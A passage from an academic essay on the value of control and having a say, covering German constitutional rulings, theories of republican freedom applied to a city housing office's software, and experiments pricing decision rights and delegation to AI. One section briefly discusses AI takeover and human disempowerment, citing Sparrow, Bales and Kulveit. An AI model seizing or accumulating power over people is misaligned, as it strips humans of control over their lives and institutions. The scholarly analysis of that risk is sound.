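Germany's Federal Constitutional Court lets a voter sue over a loss that every other voter shares. Article 38 of the constitution gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag, the national parliament. In the Maastricht case, decided in 1993, Manfred Brunner, a former European Commission official, challenged Germany's approval of the treaty that created the European Union. He could still vote, but he complained that his vote would count for less because the Bundestag would have less to decide.

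The judges accepted that this could violate his rights. They reasoned that citizens use their votes to authorise and influence the people who govern them. If the Bundestag gave away so much power that elections no longer had this effect, citizens would lose what Article 38 guarantees, even though they could still vote. A loss of influence violates the right only if it reaches the core of democracy that another article of the constitution protects even against amendment.

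To decide whether the treaty went that far, the judges asked whether the Bundestag would keep tasks of substantial weight, and whether the treaty defined the transferred powers clearly enough for its members to know what they were approving. If the powers were vague, European institutions could extend them without anyone having voted for it. The judges found that the treaty passed both tests.

The Lisbon judgment (2009), about a later EU treaty, was more specific. The court named five areas in which a democracy needs enough room to make its own decisions:

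- criminal law
- the use of force by the police and the army
- taxation and public spending
- social welfare
- cultural matters such as family law, schools and religion

The court again allowed the treaty, but it rejected part of an accompanying German law. The treaty let governments extend some EU powers later without a full new treaty, and the court held that Germany's government must first get parliament's approval. This closely resembles the difference between delegating and ceding, since the court focused on whether parliament could still control the next step.

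The list of five areas is less convincing. The court defended it largely by saying that these subjects had long been considered especially sensitive, but that would also have been true of some powers Germany had already transferred, such as control of its currency. The limit is unclear even for public spending, where the loss of control should be easiest to measure. In 2011 the court considered German guarantees of about €170 billion for Greece and other eurozone countries. It asked whether paying them would leave the Bundestag with practically no control over the budget for a considerable time, and largely deferred to the Bundestag's own judgment on that question.

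The PSPP judgment (2020) concerned power that nobody had agreed to transfer. The European Central Bank had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds under its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). Several groups of German citizens complained that the bank was exceeding its powers and that their own government and parliament had done nothing about it. In such cases, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court intervenes only if an EU institution has obviously exceeded its powers and caused a significant shift of power away from the member states.

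The court found, by seven votes to one, that the bank had not shown that it had weighed its monetary aims against the programme's wider economic effects, for example on savers and house prices. The CJEU had already approved the programme, but the German judges refused to follow its ruling. They held that the German government and the Bundestag had violated the voters' rights by failing to object. The bank then supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the Bundestag declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued.

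The voters had therefore won an explanation without having to show that the bond purchases had cost them anything. An explanation is a sensible remedy for a loss of control, but it is hard to see how one poorly justified programme could make their votes meaningless when the Bundestag still decided almost everything it had decided before. The complaint makes more sense as one about authorisation, because voters can't hold anyone responsible for a power that nobody granted.

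Critics say the court has given everyone standing to sue. German law generally rejects lawsuits by people with no personal stake, but Article 38 gives every voter a stake in the limits of EU power. Some critics were judges on the court. In a 2014 dissent in a case about an earlier bond-buying plan, Judge Michael Gerhardt warned that the court was moving towards a general right to have the law enforced. In 2020 three judges dissented when the court let a voter challenge the approval of a European patent court on the ground that too few members of the Bundestag had voted for it. About 35 had been present, but the constitution required a two-thirds majority of all members.

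The court argues in its defence that Article 38 protects only the core of democracy and does not let voters challenge the legality of ordinary majority decisions. The patent case makes that harder to believe, because the court decided it on a majority requirement and not on how much power the Bundestag would keep.

Even if a loss that everyone shares is still a loss, that does not settle whether judges or politicians should deal with it. Jackson thought it should be left to politics, which is reasonable when voters can still change the decision at the next election, but much less so when their complaint is that elections no longer affect it.

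### Respect, equality and results

In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), three prisoners complained that the Parole Board, which decides whether prisoners can safely be released, had refused them oral hearings. The UK Supreme Court agreed that this was unfair and declared that the board had acted unlawfully, but the men received no damages. Lord Reed held that the need for a hearing does not depend on how likely the prisoner is to be released.

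Lord Reed's first reason was that hearings lead to better decisions. He also argued that people are entitled to a procedure that respects them as persons with something relevant to say, and cited the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), Waldron contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A person has a point of view, and the decision-maker has to pay attention to it. Keeping an accurate file on the person is not enough, because a surveyor can do the same for a house.

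Lord Reed mentioned the sense of injustice that people feel when nobody listens to them. Economists can treat being heard as something people value for its own sake, which they call procedural utility. Waldron's argument, however, does not depend on how people feel, so it would apply equally to a housing applicant who never learned that no officer had read her file.

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), Waldron defends voting on the grounds that people sincerely disagree about justice but still need common laws. Counting their votes equally gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's less. A judge who overrules them may have the better answer, but the people who lose can reasonably ask why the judge's opinion should count for more than theirs.

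In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that everyone's judgement is biased towards their own interests and experience, so even well-meaning rulers tend to arrange society to suit themselves. An equal say protects people against this bias. It also lets them see that others treat them as equals, which he considers essential to justice. Someone without a vote has good reason to think that the rest of society gives their interests less weight.

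Both arguments are about some people having more say than others, so they do not fully cover a loss that everyone shares. If software made most public decisions, every citizen's vote would matter less, but no citizen would rank below another. Christiano could object if the software favoured the interests of the people who built or owned it, but otherwise citizens would still have an equal say, though in very little. The German judges' argument fits this case better, because a vote can lose its content for everyone at once.

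Richard Arneson, another political philosopher, thinks people have no basic right to a say. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he points out that voters exercise power over other people by helping to choose laws everyone must obey. He argues that such power must be justified by its results, especially by how well it protects people's more basic rights. If another system reliably protected those rights better, keeping equal votes would sacrifice the people that system could have protected. He also denies that giving some people less power necessarily insults them, since people may differ in how well they can use it. Arneson can still support democracy, as long as it produces better results than the alternatives.

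This argument is powerful when the results differ. An innocent prisoner would rather have a careless hearing that freed him than a respectful one that kept him in prison. But when two procedures produce the same results, Arneson must be indifferent between them. He would have to say that nothing of basic importance was lost when officials turned away the 900 voters, unless turning people away makes bad results more likely in future.

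Arneson's objection to unearned power also applies more naturally to votes than to hearings. Piphus and the three prisoners wanted someone who had power over them to listen before using it. They were not asking for power over anyone, so the objection gives no reason to refuse them. By contrast, when Powell considered damages, he was more willing to treat the loss of a vote as deserving compensation than the loss of a hearing.

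## The view that depending on another's will is itself a loss of freedom

Ashby and Piphus each complained of something an official had done to them. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, think people lose freedom if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody has yet done so.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of this view. His central example is a slave whose kind master lets him work, travel and speak as he likes and never punishes him. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, this slave is free for as long as his master stays kind. Republicans such as Pettit think he is unfree throughout, because everything he does depends on his master's permission.

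Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, starts from Isaiah Berlin's comparison of a person's options to doors. Berlin thought a choice is free only if all the doors are open, even the ones the person doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit agrees, but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Anyone who walks through an open door then does so only because the doorkeeper lets them.

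Pettit also uses Berlin's argument about the prisoner against Berlin's own view. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) quotes Pettit's answer that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful".

Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading someone about it. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions has the power to interfere with her even if he lets her say what she likes at election time.

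Someone can also interfere without dominating. Simpson explains this with the example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. The friend restricts the drinker's choices, but on terms the drinker set. If the friend had imposed the same delay out of concern, without being asked, he would have been dominating the drinker. A council that buys software is in the drinker's position as long as it can still take back the control it handed over.

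### When power is under control

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, define a free choice as one in which nobody else has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily". The ability is controlled only if something checks it whatever the powerful person wants. A master's kindness doesn't meet this condition, and neither does his sincere belief that interfering would be wrong, because he could change his mind. A law that would punish him comes closer to meeting it. Republican theorists disagree about whether the person at risk must exercise the control or whether courts and other people can do so for them.

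No protection is complete, so Pettit offers two tests of how much is enough. The eyeball test, which applies between private parties, is whether people can look others in the eye without the others' power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. A timid person with no such reason passes, while a slave fails even if defiant. The test covers basic liberties such as speech, movement and changing jobs, not every choice.

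States have to interfere with people to govern, so Pettit applies a separate "tough-luck" test to them. If the state builds a prison behind someone's house, that person should have good reason to blame bad luck rather than the ill will or indifference of officials. Passing the test requires citizens to share control of the government equally, through elections, limits on official power, and ways to challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

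Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that a decision made by hostile officials still passes this test if the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without their hostility. Lord Dyson reasoned similarly when he awarded Lumba £1, but he was measuring the loss a breach had caused, while Pettit asks whether citizens live under a power they cannot control.

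Both tests depend on what counts as a good reason, which Pettit leaves to local standards. They work well in clear cases such as slavery but badly in borderline cases, where people will disagree about whether someone's deference is reasonable.

### Kant's independence and Raz's autonomy

The stranger's undetected nap in B's bed illustrates another version of the view. Immanuel Kant thought everyone has a right to independence from other people's choices. Ripstein develops this idea in *Force and Freedom* (2009), arguing that people are entitled to decide what their bodies and belongings are for. The stranger wrongs B by using the bed for his own purposes instead of B's, even if he leaves it exactly as he found it. Slavery is wrong for the same reason, since even a kind master decides what the slave is for.

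Pettit, in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, treats Kant's independence as effectively the same as non-domination. Ripstein's version gives the housing applicants less basis for complaint, because the city owns the homes and the office uses nothing of theirs except the files they handed over for that purpose. A Kantian could still complain that officials hold their power on the public's behalf and have stopped exercising it. That complaint is about public duty and doesn't depend on anyone having taken what belonged to an applicant.

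Whether domination is a harm or a wrong depends on why freedom matters. According to Lovett and Pettit, republicans usually value non-domination because it is good for people. On that view, losing it is a harm. The philosopher Rainer Forst instead bases the value of non-domination on what people owe each other, which makes domination primarily a wrong.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes autonomous people as partly shaping their own lives. To do this, they need the mental abilities to make plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only choices are such things as whether to eat now or later. The man may be comfortable, but he cannot shape his own life. Raz therefore counts lost opportunities as a harm, even to someone who keeps their health and money.

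This argument answers sceptics in their own terms, because it makes the loss a setback to someone's well-being. But Raz asks whether people have adequate options, not whether they have every option they once had. The 9,520 applicants with correct decisions have the same homes open to them as before and have lost the chance to persuade one official, so most of them still have plenty of ways to direct their lives. The loss would be more serious if every landlord, lender and employer in the city used the same recommender, because someone it misjudged would then have nowhere else to go.

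### Whether the loss is only a risk

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think republicans have mistaken a risk of interference for a separate kind of unfreedom. In their view, people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from doing things, and overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to them. A slave who depends on his master's goodwill can speak his mind or stop flattering him, but he probably can't do both without being punished. He has therefore lost some freedom even if the master never interferes with him, and how much depends on how likely the punishment is.

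Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everyone in a village but wants only to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks that if there is practically no chance the giant will ever bother the villagers, they are as free as they would be without him. Republicans have to say that the villagers are less free, unless something besides the giant's good nature restrains him.

Pettit replies that people who live under someone's power have two separate complaints: that this person may interfere with them, and that this person already has the power to do so. Only the first weakens as interference becomes less likely. He contrasts this with the possibility that someone will acquire such power one day, which should worry people only as far as it is likely.

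A simple game in Ingham and Lovett (2019), *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, helps explain the second complaint. Suppose *A* would like to stop *B* from leaving the house. Let *v* be how strongly *A* wants this, and *c* how much *A* would lose by doing it. *A* will step in whenever *v* is greater than *c*. For a slave's master, *c* is close to zero, so a bad mood is enough. For a housemate, *c* includes a long prison sentence, so only a deranged housemate would do it. Ingham and Lovett think it reasonable to ignore the deranged housemate. They reject as too strong a version of republicanism in which no possible preference can be ignored.

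But if the reason for ignoring him is that such people are rare, then probability matters after all, and Carter and Kramer are partly right. A better reason is that *c* depends on laws and institutions, which people can inspect and change, while *v* depends on what someone happens to want. This supports deterring interference even when nobody can estimate how likely it is, as with a new kind of power. It doesn't show that the villagers are unfree. There seems to be little they should do differently about the giant, except perhaps stay on good terms with him.

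### Whether any group could dominate

Simpson accepts that the slave of a kindly master is unfree but argues that, by the same standard, everyone else is too. Citizens need enough collective power to resist the state, which would otherwise dominate them. But if they can act together against the state, they can also act together against any one person, so each of them is at the mercy of either the state or the other citizens.

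Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. None is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together, so the slave still depends on their goodwill and would be wise to keep it. Simpson compares him to a Dalit, a member of a group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. The villagers have all come to reject caste, so the Dalit no longer worries about an attack. But only their convictions have changed, and republicans hold that good convictions in the powerful cannot make anyone free. Presidents and generals are in the same position, since enough people acting together could overpower them too.

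Lovett and Pettit answer that a group has a power only if its members are in a position to use it. A woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could attack her if they worked together. Even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it unless each knew that the other was willing and there was an obvious plan to follow, and asking around would be dangerous. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them ordered a Black customer out, the rest would back up the order, so they dominated the Black customer before anyone spoke.

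Ingham and Lovett similarly argue that a group has an ability only if its members would actually coordinate when each of them cared enough about the aim. Most groups of strangers would not, so they lack the ability. Citizens of a working democracy can still control their government, because protesters know that others will support them. Pettit compares citizens to drivers, who can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

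This answer works well for strangers in a park but less well for the three masters, who could agree on a plan in a minute. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters. But if the masters have no plan yet, Lovett and Pettit attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire the power to interfere. So a slave with good reason to flatter his masters might not count as dominated, even though the first slave was called unfree partly because he needed to flatter his master.

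### Whether the complaint is really about inferiority

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people's real objection is to being somebody's inferior. As Pettit presents Kolodny's view, greater power makes someone a superior only if it registers with the people involved, for example because the stronger person uses or welcomes it, or the weaker one submits to it. The relationship is less objectionable if it is brief, narrow in scope or easy to leave.

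Pettit replies with the example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's account, Nora's problem would disappear if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretted his power. It would also follow that Nora could end the problem herself by being defiant, and would be partly to blame if she failed to. Pettit thinks Nora needs the law to change.

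The objection has more force against the eyeball test, which seems to be about equality as much as power. MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that if equally powerful people can dominate each other, domination can no longer be a denial of equal status or an inability to look others in the eye. Domination would also poorly explain what is wrong with the kindly master. Republicans can avoid this by requiring unequal power, but then their complaint is partly about inequality.

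The two views differ on a housing applicant who doesn't know how the office works. On Pettit's view, she can count as dominated, since people can live under a power they know nothing about. For Kolodny, a power that nobody notices, uses or welcomes makes no one inferior. He also thinks only individual people can be superiors, so she could be inferior to an officer or a manager at the vendor, but not to the city, the company or the software.

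### City, vendor or software

The city had power over applicants long before it bought the recommender. In the first year an officer could favour a polite applicant or leave an annoying one's file at the bottom of the pile. Software may leave less room for this. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram (2022) that algorithmic government may protect republican freedom better than human rule does, mainly because automation reduces officials' discretion. They accept that algorithms could also make domination worse. If the recommender treats similar families alike, they have less reason to be deferential to officers, and a republican may have to count the third year as an improvement in that respect.

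But someone can change the recommender. If the vendor could send an update that gave less weight to disability without anyone at the city noticing, it would be a doorkeeper for every disabled applicant, even if it never sent the update. In Pettit's view, a company can dominate people because it can make and carry out plans as a body.

He also requires dominators to know that they have the power to interfere. The vendor presumably knows that it can change the recommendations, but it may not know that the officers have stopped checking them, and so may think of its software as giving advice that officers can reject. On this account, the vendor could come to dominate the applicants only when the city emails it to say that officers no longer check. This is strange, because the applicants' position seems just as precarious the day before the email.

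The city and the vendor could both be responsible. In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2023), the philosopher Jonne Maas argues that people judged by a risk-prediction system depend on its developers and on the organisation that uses it, and that this dependence is domination when neither has to answer to them. Maas recommends outside audits and ways for the people affected to contest the system.

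The software itself is less likely to be a dominator. Pettit defines an agent broadly as a system that reliably achieves a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its representation of the world. A recommender might come close to meeting this definition, but a program that only scores files has no representation of its power over anyone. It is more like a law that leaves workers at an employer's mercy. Republican theorists say such structures dominate people only in a derived sense, by enabling somebody else to dominate them.

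More capable AI systems might have this kind of power over people. Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales thinks this is fairly clear if AI systems ever gain control of armies and economies, since they could then plausibly control people if they wanted to. He therefore concentrates on power that AI systems might actually use.

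Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power to AI systems:

- Domination is being under another's illegitimate power. A basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent to it and he uses it for their benefit.
- Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for example because AI systems make it hard to get food or shelter.
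- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

He writes about AI systems seizing power, but these distinctions also help describe slower changes. The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe is mostly disenfranchisement without incapacitation, because people lose influence but stay rich. In the housing office example, the council suffers a local version of disenfranchisement if it can no longer make its own rules take effect. If the vendor's managers decide instead, people are still in charge, but the city did not elect them.

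The software may also be under nobody's control. If neither the city nor the vendor can predict or steer its recommendations, it is hard to name anyone who could use it to interfere with applicants at will. Applicants would have no more say than before, but republicans would have nobody to accuse of dominating them. Pettit's partial answer is that an injustice can exist without an offender. For instance, when a new technology makes people's skills worthless, they can complain to the state because it can put things right, even if it did not cause the problem.

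### A contract the city can cancel

The city's right to end the contract gives it little control over the vendor if replacing the software takes too long. Suppose the city can leave with 90 days' notice, but finding a new system and retraining officers would take 18 months. At 10,000 applications a year, the office would have to decide 15,000 cases in the meantime, either with the old software or with officers who have forgotten how. The city would be in much the same position as a worker who has the right to resign when there are no other jobs. If the city kept some officers in practice by having them decide files without the software, it could leave sooner, and the vendor would have more reason to treat it well.

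Even an easy exit mainly protects the city, because applicants can't cancel anything. A council that acts on their complaints might protect them somewhat, but a family with an urgent case needs someone who can overrule the recommendation immediately.

An inspector could check much of this without finding an applicant who got a worse result. The inspector could ask how long it would take to replace the vendor and how much it would cost. They could also ask whether an officer can overrule the software without a manager's approval, whether anyone still knows enough to do so, and whether the office must give reasons that an applicant can challenge. The answers would show whether anyone outside the vendor could stop a bad update.

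Pettit lists five ways in which a power over someone's choice can vary: how comfortable its holder is with interfering, whether the power is lasting or a matter of luck, whether the holder uses it, what kind of interference it allows, and how much difficulty or danger stands in the way. These would not produce a score. Pettit accepts that they make it complicated to judge how free someone is, and prefers to ask whether people have enough protection to count as equals.

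Suppose one city can replace its vendor within a month but never explains its decisions, while another explains its decisions fully but can't leave its contract for five years. A republican could find both arrangements inadequate without being able to say which is worse or what either city should pay.

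## The view that control is a good with a price

Economists compare unlike things by asking how much of one people would give up to have more of the other. If someone would rather have £80 and a say than £100 and no say, the say is worth at least £20 to them. On this view, control is a good, like leisure, and people who lose it are worse off even if they keep everything else. Republicans had no way to rank a city that never explains its decisions against one that can't leave its contract, but an economist could try to find out what people would pay to avoid each.

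### Why the usual calculation leaves control out

Standard welfare economics judges a situation by how well it satisfies people's preferences over outcomes. An outcome could include who made the decision, but economists usually describe only what people end up with. If *u*(*x*) is how much a person wants option *x*, then the value of having a whole set of options *A* is the value of the best option in it:

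V(*A*) = the largest *u*(*x*) for any *x* in *A*

On the sceptic's view, a menu is worth as much to a diner as the best dish on it. If soup is worth 10 to the diner, fish 7 and pie 4, the menu is worth 10. The diner still gets 10 if the kitchen runs out of fish and pie, or if the waiter brings soup without asking, so losing the other options, or the choice itself, does not make the diner worse off.

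Economists recognise one reason to keep options open. A diner who orders on Monday for Friday may not know what she will want, and in 1979 David Kreps showed how to model her preference for flexibility. But this preference is only for a better dinner, so it gives her no reason to object if a waiter who can predict her order exactly chooses for her on Friday.

### Counting options

In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried to rank sets of options purely by how much freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three axioms:

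- Any set with one option offers the same freedom as any other set with one option, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which the set with more options offers more freedom. Suppose one traveller can go by train or bus, and another by car or bicycle. By the first axiom, having only the train offers as much freedom as having only the car. Adding the bus to both makes {train, bus} equal to {car, bus}. Similarly, the bus alone is equal to the bicycle alone, and adding the car to both makes {car, bus} equal to {car, bicycle}. So the two travellers are equally free. The same steps work for sets of any size, and by the second axiom, adding an option always increases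 freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu thought poorly of this rule because it treats a second train in a different colour as adding as much freedom as a bicycle would. They suspected that the third axiom was at fault, since it ignores how similar the options are.

Amartya Sen objected to ranking freedom without considering what people want. Under the rule, a person choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone choosing among three excellent ones. He concluded that the value of a set of options has to depend partly on people's preferences, or on what they have reason to prefer. But that brings back the problem of the waiter, because someone can have excellent options and no say in which one they get.

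Sen responded by distinguishing the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is what people are able to achieve, from the process aspect, which includes whether they make the decision themselves. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he describes a man, Kim, who decides to stay at home one Sunday. In one version, thugs drag Kim out and throw him in a gutter. In another, they order him to stay at home, which he was going to do anyway. Kim spends Sunday as he had planned in the second version, but the thugs have still interfered with his freedom.

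Sen would describe the outcome as including the thugs who order Kim to stay at home. Once the description covers how a result came about, Kim can prefer staying at home freely to staying there under orders, and an economist can ask how much he would pay for the difference. Sen's distinction doesn't provide that figure, and it allows for rights that matter regardless of what people would pay for them.

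### Pricing a decision right

People usually expect to choose better than anyone else would, so it is hard to find out what they would pay for control itself. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate the desire for control from the desire for a better outcome.

Each round has a principal, who starts with the right to make a decision, and an agent, who may receive that right. Whoever ends up with it chooses between two versions of a project, which usually favour different players, and sets an effort level from 0 to 100. The effort level is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and higher effort costs that player more.

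1. The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide. The agent has already chosen his effort, but she doesn't know it. He gets the decision only if his effort reaches her minimum, so her best strategy is to name the point at which she doesn't mind who decides.
2. She chooses the project and effort she will use if she keeps the decision.
3. Her answers define two lotteries. In one game, a principal who chooses an effort of 50 has an even chance of 195 or 75 points if she keeps the decision. If her minimum for the agent is 40, then delegating at that point gives her a 40 percent chance of 190 points and a 60 percent chance of 100.
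4. Later she sees both lotteries again, mixed in with others and without any mention of the earlier game. For each one, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead.

Suppose she prices the lottery from keeping the decision at 100 points and the lottery from delegating it at 117 (both prices are invented). In the first step she was indifferent between the two, although delegating offered a lottery worth 17 points more to her. Making the decision herself must therefore have been worth 17 points:

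100 + value of control = 117

Bartling and colleagues found that 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, priced the delegation lotteries an average of 16.7 percent higher than the control lotteries. The gap was positive for 83 percent of them and negative for 16 percent. It appeared in all ten versions of the game and roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled, so people weren't just paying a small fixed amount for the pleasure of deciding.

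The experimenters also tested other explanations. Principals who particularly disliked losing money did not have larger gaps. Principals also did not seem to believe they would have better luck if they rolled the dice themselves, since 91 percent would pay nothing to do so.

The gap's existence is better established than its size. When Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average winnings instead of the prices people put on them, the gap was only 7.1 percent. Using people's own prices makes sense because they take account of how people feel about risk. But anyone using the gap to set compensation would have to explain why it is more than twice as large by one measure as by the other.

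Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a simpler task in which participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of who was likely to be right, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time to maximize their expected earnings, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets.

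Because the calculation uses people's own estimates, overconfidence isn't counted as a wish for control. The two are easy to confuse outside the laboratory, where a manager who refuses to delegate may just think too highly of her own judgement. The 2012 version of *The Control Premium* used people with accurate beliefs as the comparison, and a wish for control was the only possible explanation for just 34 percent of the excess bets on oneself.

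### What people were paying for

Someone might want to keep the right to decide to avoid depending on another person, to have power over another person, or to carry out their own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by repeating the Zurich game with different agents. Some principals played against a human. Others played against a computer program that represented no one, so they could neither depend on another person nor have power over one. A third group played against a program that decided on behalf of a human who had no say.

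When the alternative is the program alone, the value of control measures self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. When the passive human is added, the value also includes power, and when that human decides, it also includes independence. Among 274 principals, self-reliance was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Neither of the other motives added a significant amount, and in Japan both estimates were slightly negative.

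The principals seemed to mind losing control just as much when nobody else gained it. This is awkward for republicans, who think losing control is bad because somebody else gains it. However, Ferreira and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, found that people did value independence from others.

A newer study also suggests that it matters who takes over. In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp asked each participant to make ten choices between lotteries, and used the answers to find two that the participant liked equally. They then asked what the participant would pay to pick one of the two instead of letting a stranger pick. Choosing could not improve the participant's result, so this is close to a pure test of whether people value control when nothing else is at stake.

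On average, the 1,422 participants would pay 5 percent of what the lottery was worth. But that average combines people who wanted opposite things:

| | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | – |
| Would pay to let someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

When a coin toss replaced the stranger, the average payment fell from 67 points to 33, so about half the value seems to have come from not wanting another person to decide. The results may differ from the French and Japanese ones because of the task. In the Zurich game, a principal who keeps control has a plan to carry out, while someone picking between two equally good lotteries has almost none.

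Freundt and colleagues can't rule out the alternative explanation that some people dislike leaving things to chance and others enjoy it. A stranger's pick is unpredictable, so it could feel much like a coin toss. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people paid more to avoid the stranger's pick than to avoid the coin toss.

Groups may value control differently from individuals. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich game in Cologne with individuals and with teams of two. Individuals had a gap of 17.0 percent, almost the same as in the original, and teams had a gap of 17.6 percent. But the 21 teams whose members were both happy with how they worked together had a gap of 8.6 percent, and in four of the ten games it was indistinguishable from zero. The other nine teams, in which someone had felt excluded or had given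 up, had a gap of 38.7 percent.

Nine teams are too few to support much of a conclusion, and teams that quarrelled may also have priced the lotteries less carefully. Still, the result raises a problem for valuing a council's loss of control. A dysfunctional council might put a higher price on its decisions than one that works well, although citizens have more reason to want the well-run council to keep its decisions.

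### Handing decisions to algorithms

People often refuse to use an algorithm even when it makes better decisions than they do. Researchers usually call this algorithm aversion and attribute it to distrust of machines, but it could also come from not wanting to hand the decision to anyone else.

In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) offered participants a menu of different payments for ceding control to an algorithm. Learning how well the algorithm performed made participants more willing to rely on it when ceding control cost them more than trusting their own judgement. They still used it too little to earn as much as they could have.

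A year later, *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) directly compared delegation to an AI and to a human expert, in one experiment on hiring decisions and another on forecasts. Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the expert, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Distrust of machines can't explain these results, but a general wish to keep decisions can explain the reluctance to delegate. Participants' greater reluctance to delegate to a human fits the finding that people pay more to avoid a stranger's choice than a coin toss.

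For some decisions, people seem glad to have an AI take over. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. Depending on their group, participants could instead hand the decision to another participant or to an AI. Across two studies with 5,639 people, significantly more delegated to an AI than to another participant. People also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, especially if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think that people wanted to avoid the responsibility and convinced themselves that the AI would handle it well.

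This may explain why people in a Zurich study valued control less when their interests conflicted most with the agent's. Bartling and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that people dislike making decisions that hurt someone else. Housing officers spend much of their time turning away families who need homes, so some of them might pay to let the software do it.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, people who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them mostly said they wanted to stay in control, while those who preferred the negotiator wanted to save mental effort. The kind of help people preferred was not the kind that got them the best results. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey, found that people who trusted AI were more likely to say they would pay for an AI service. The amount they would pay depended more consistently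 on expected savings and extra expenses. Doing some activities, such as learning or creative work, has a value that people lose if they delegate them completely, and a price for the finished task would not include that value.

All of these participants were giving up decisions of their own. The preference for AI over humans seems to reverse when people are subject to someone else's decision anyway. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks, and strong majorities wanted a human to decide. These respondents only stated a preference and gave up nothing for it. But in *Aversion to hiring algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) let participants choose who would decide whether they or another worker got a job, and the participants chose a human manager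 more often than an algorithm.

Officers and applicants in the housing office could want opposite things, and both could be right about their own interests. When an officer hands a burdensome decision to software, the officer feels relieved, but the applicant loses the chance to persuade a human. A study of what officers would pay does not measure what applicants have lost.

### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

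Experiments can put a price on one person's decision about a small gamble, but not on a share in governing a country. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer tried to measure the value of that share with happiness surveys, looking for procedural utility, or satisfaction with how a decision is made.

Switzerland's 26 cantons give citizens different powers to propose laws and hold referendums. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's democratic rights from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with the answers of about 6,000 residents surveyed between 1992 and 1994. People in cantons with stronger rights were more satisfied with their lives. For each extra point, the share who said they were completely satisfied rose by about 2.8 percentage points, after adjusting for factors such as income, age and employment.

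That could just mean that direct democracy leads to better roads and lower taxes. To check, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreigners in the same canton, who use the roads and pay the taxes but can't vote. The association between stronger rights and satisfaction was about three times as large for citizens. If the association is causal and both groups benefit equally from the policies, about two-thirds of the citizens' gain in satisfaction comes from having a say.

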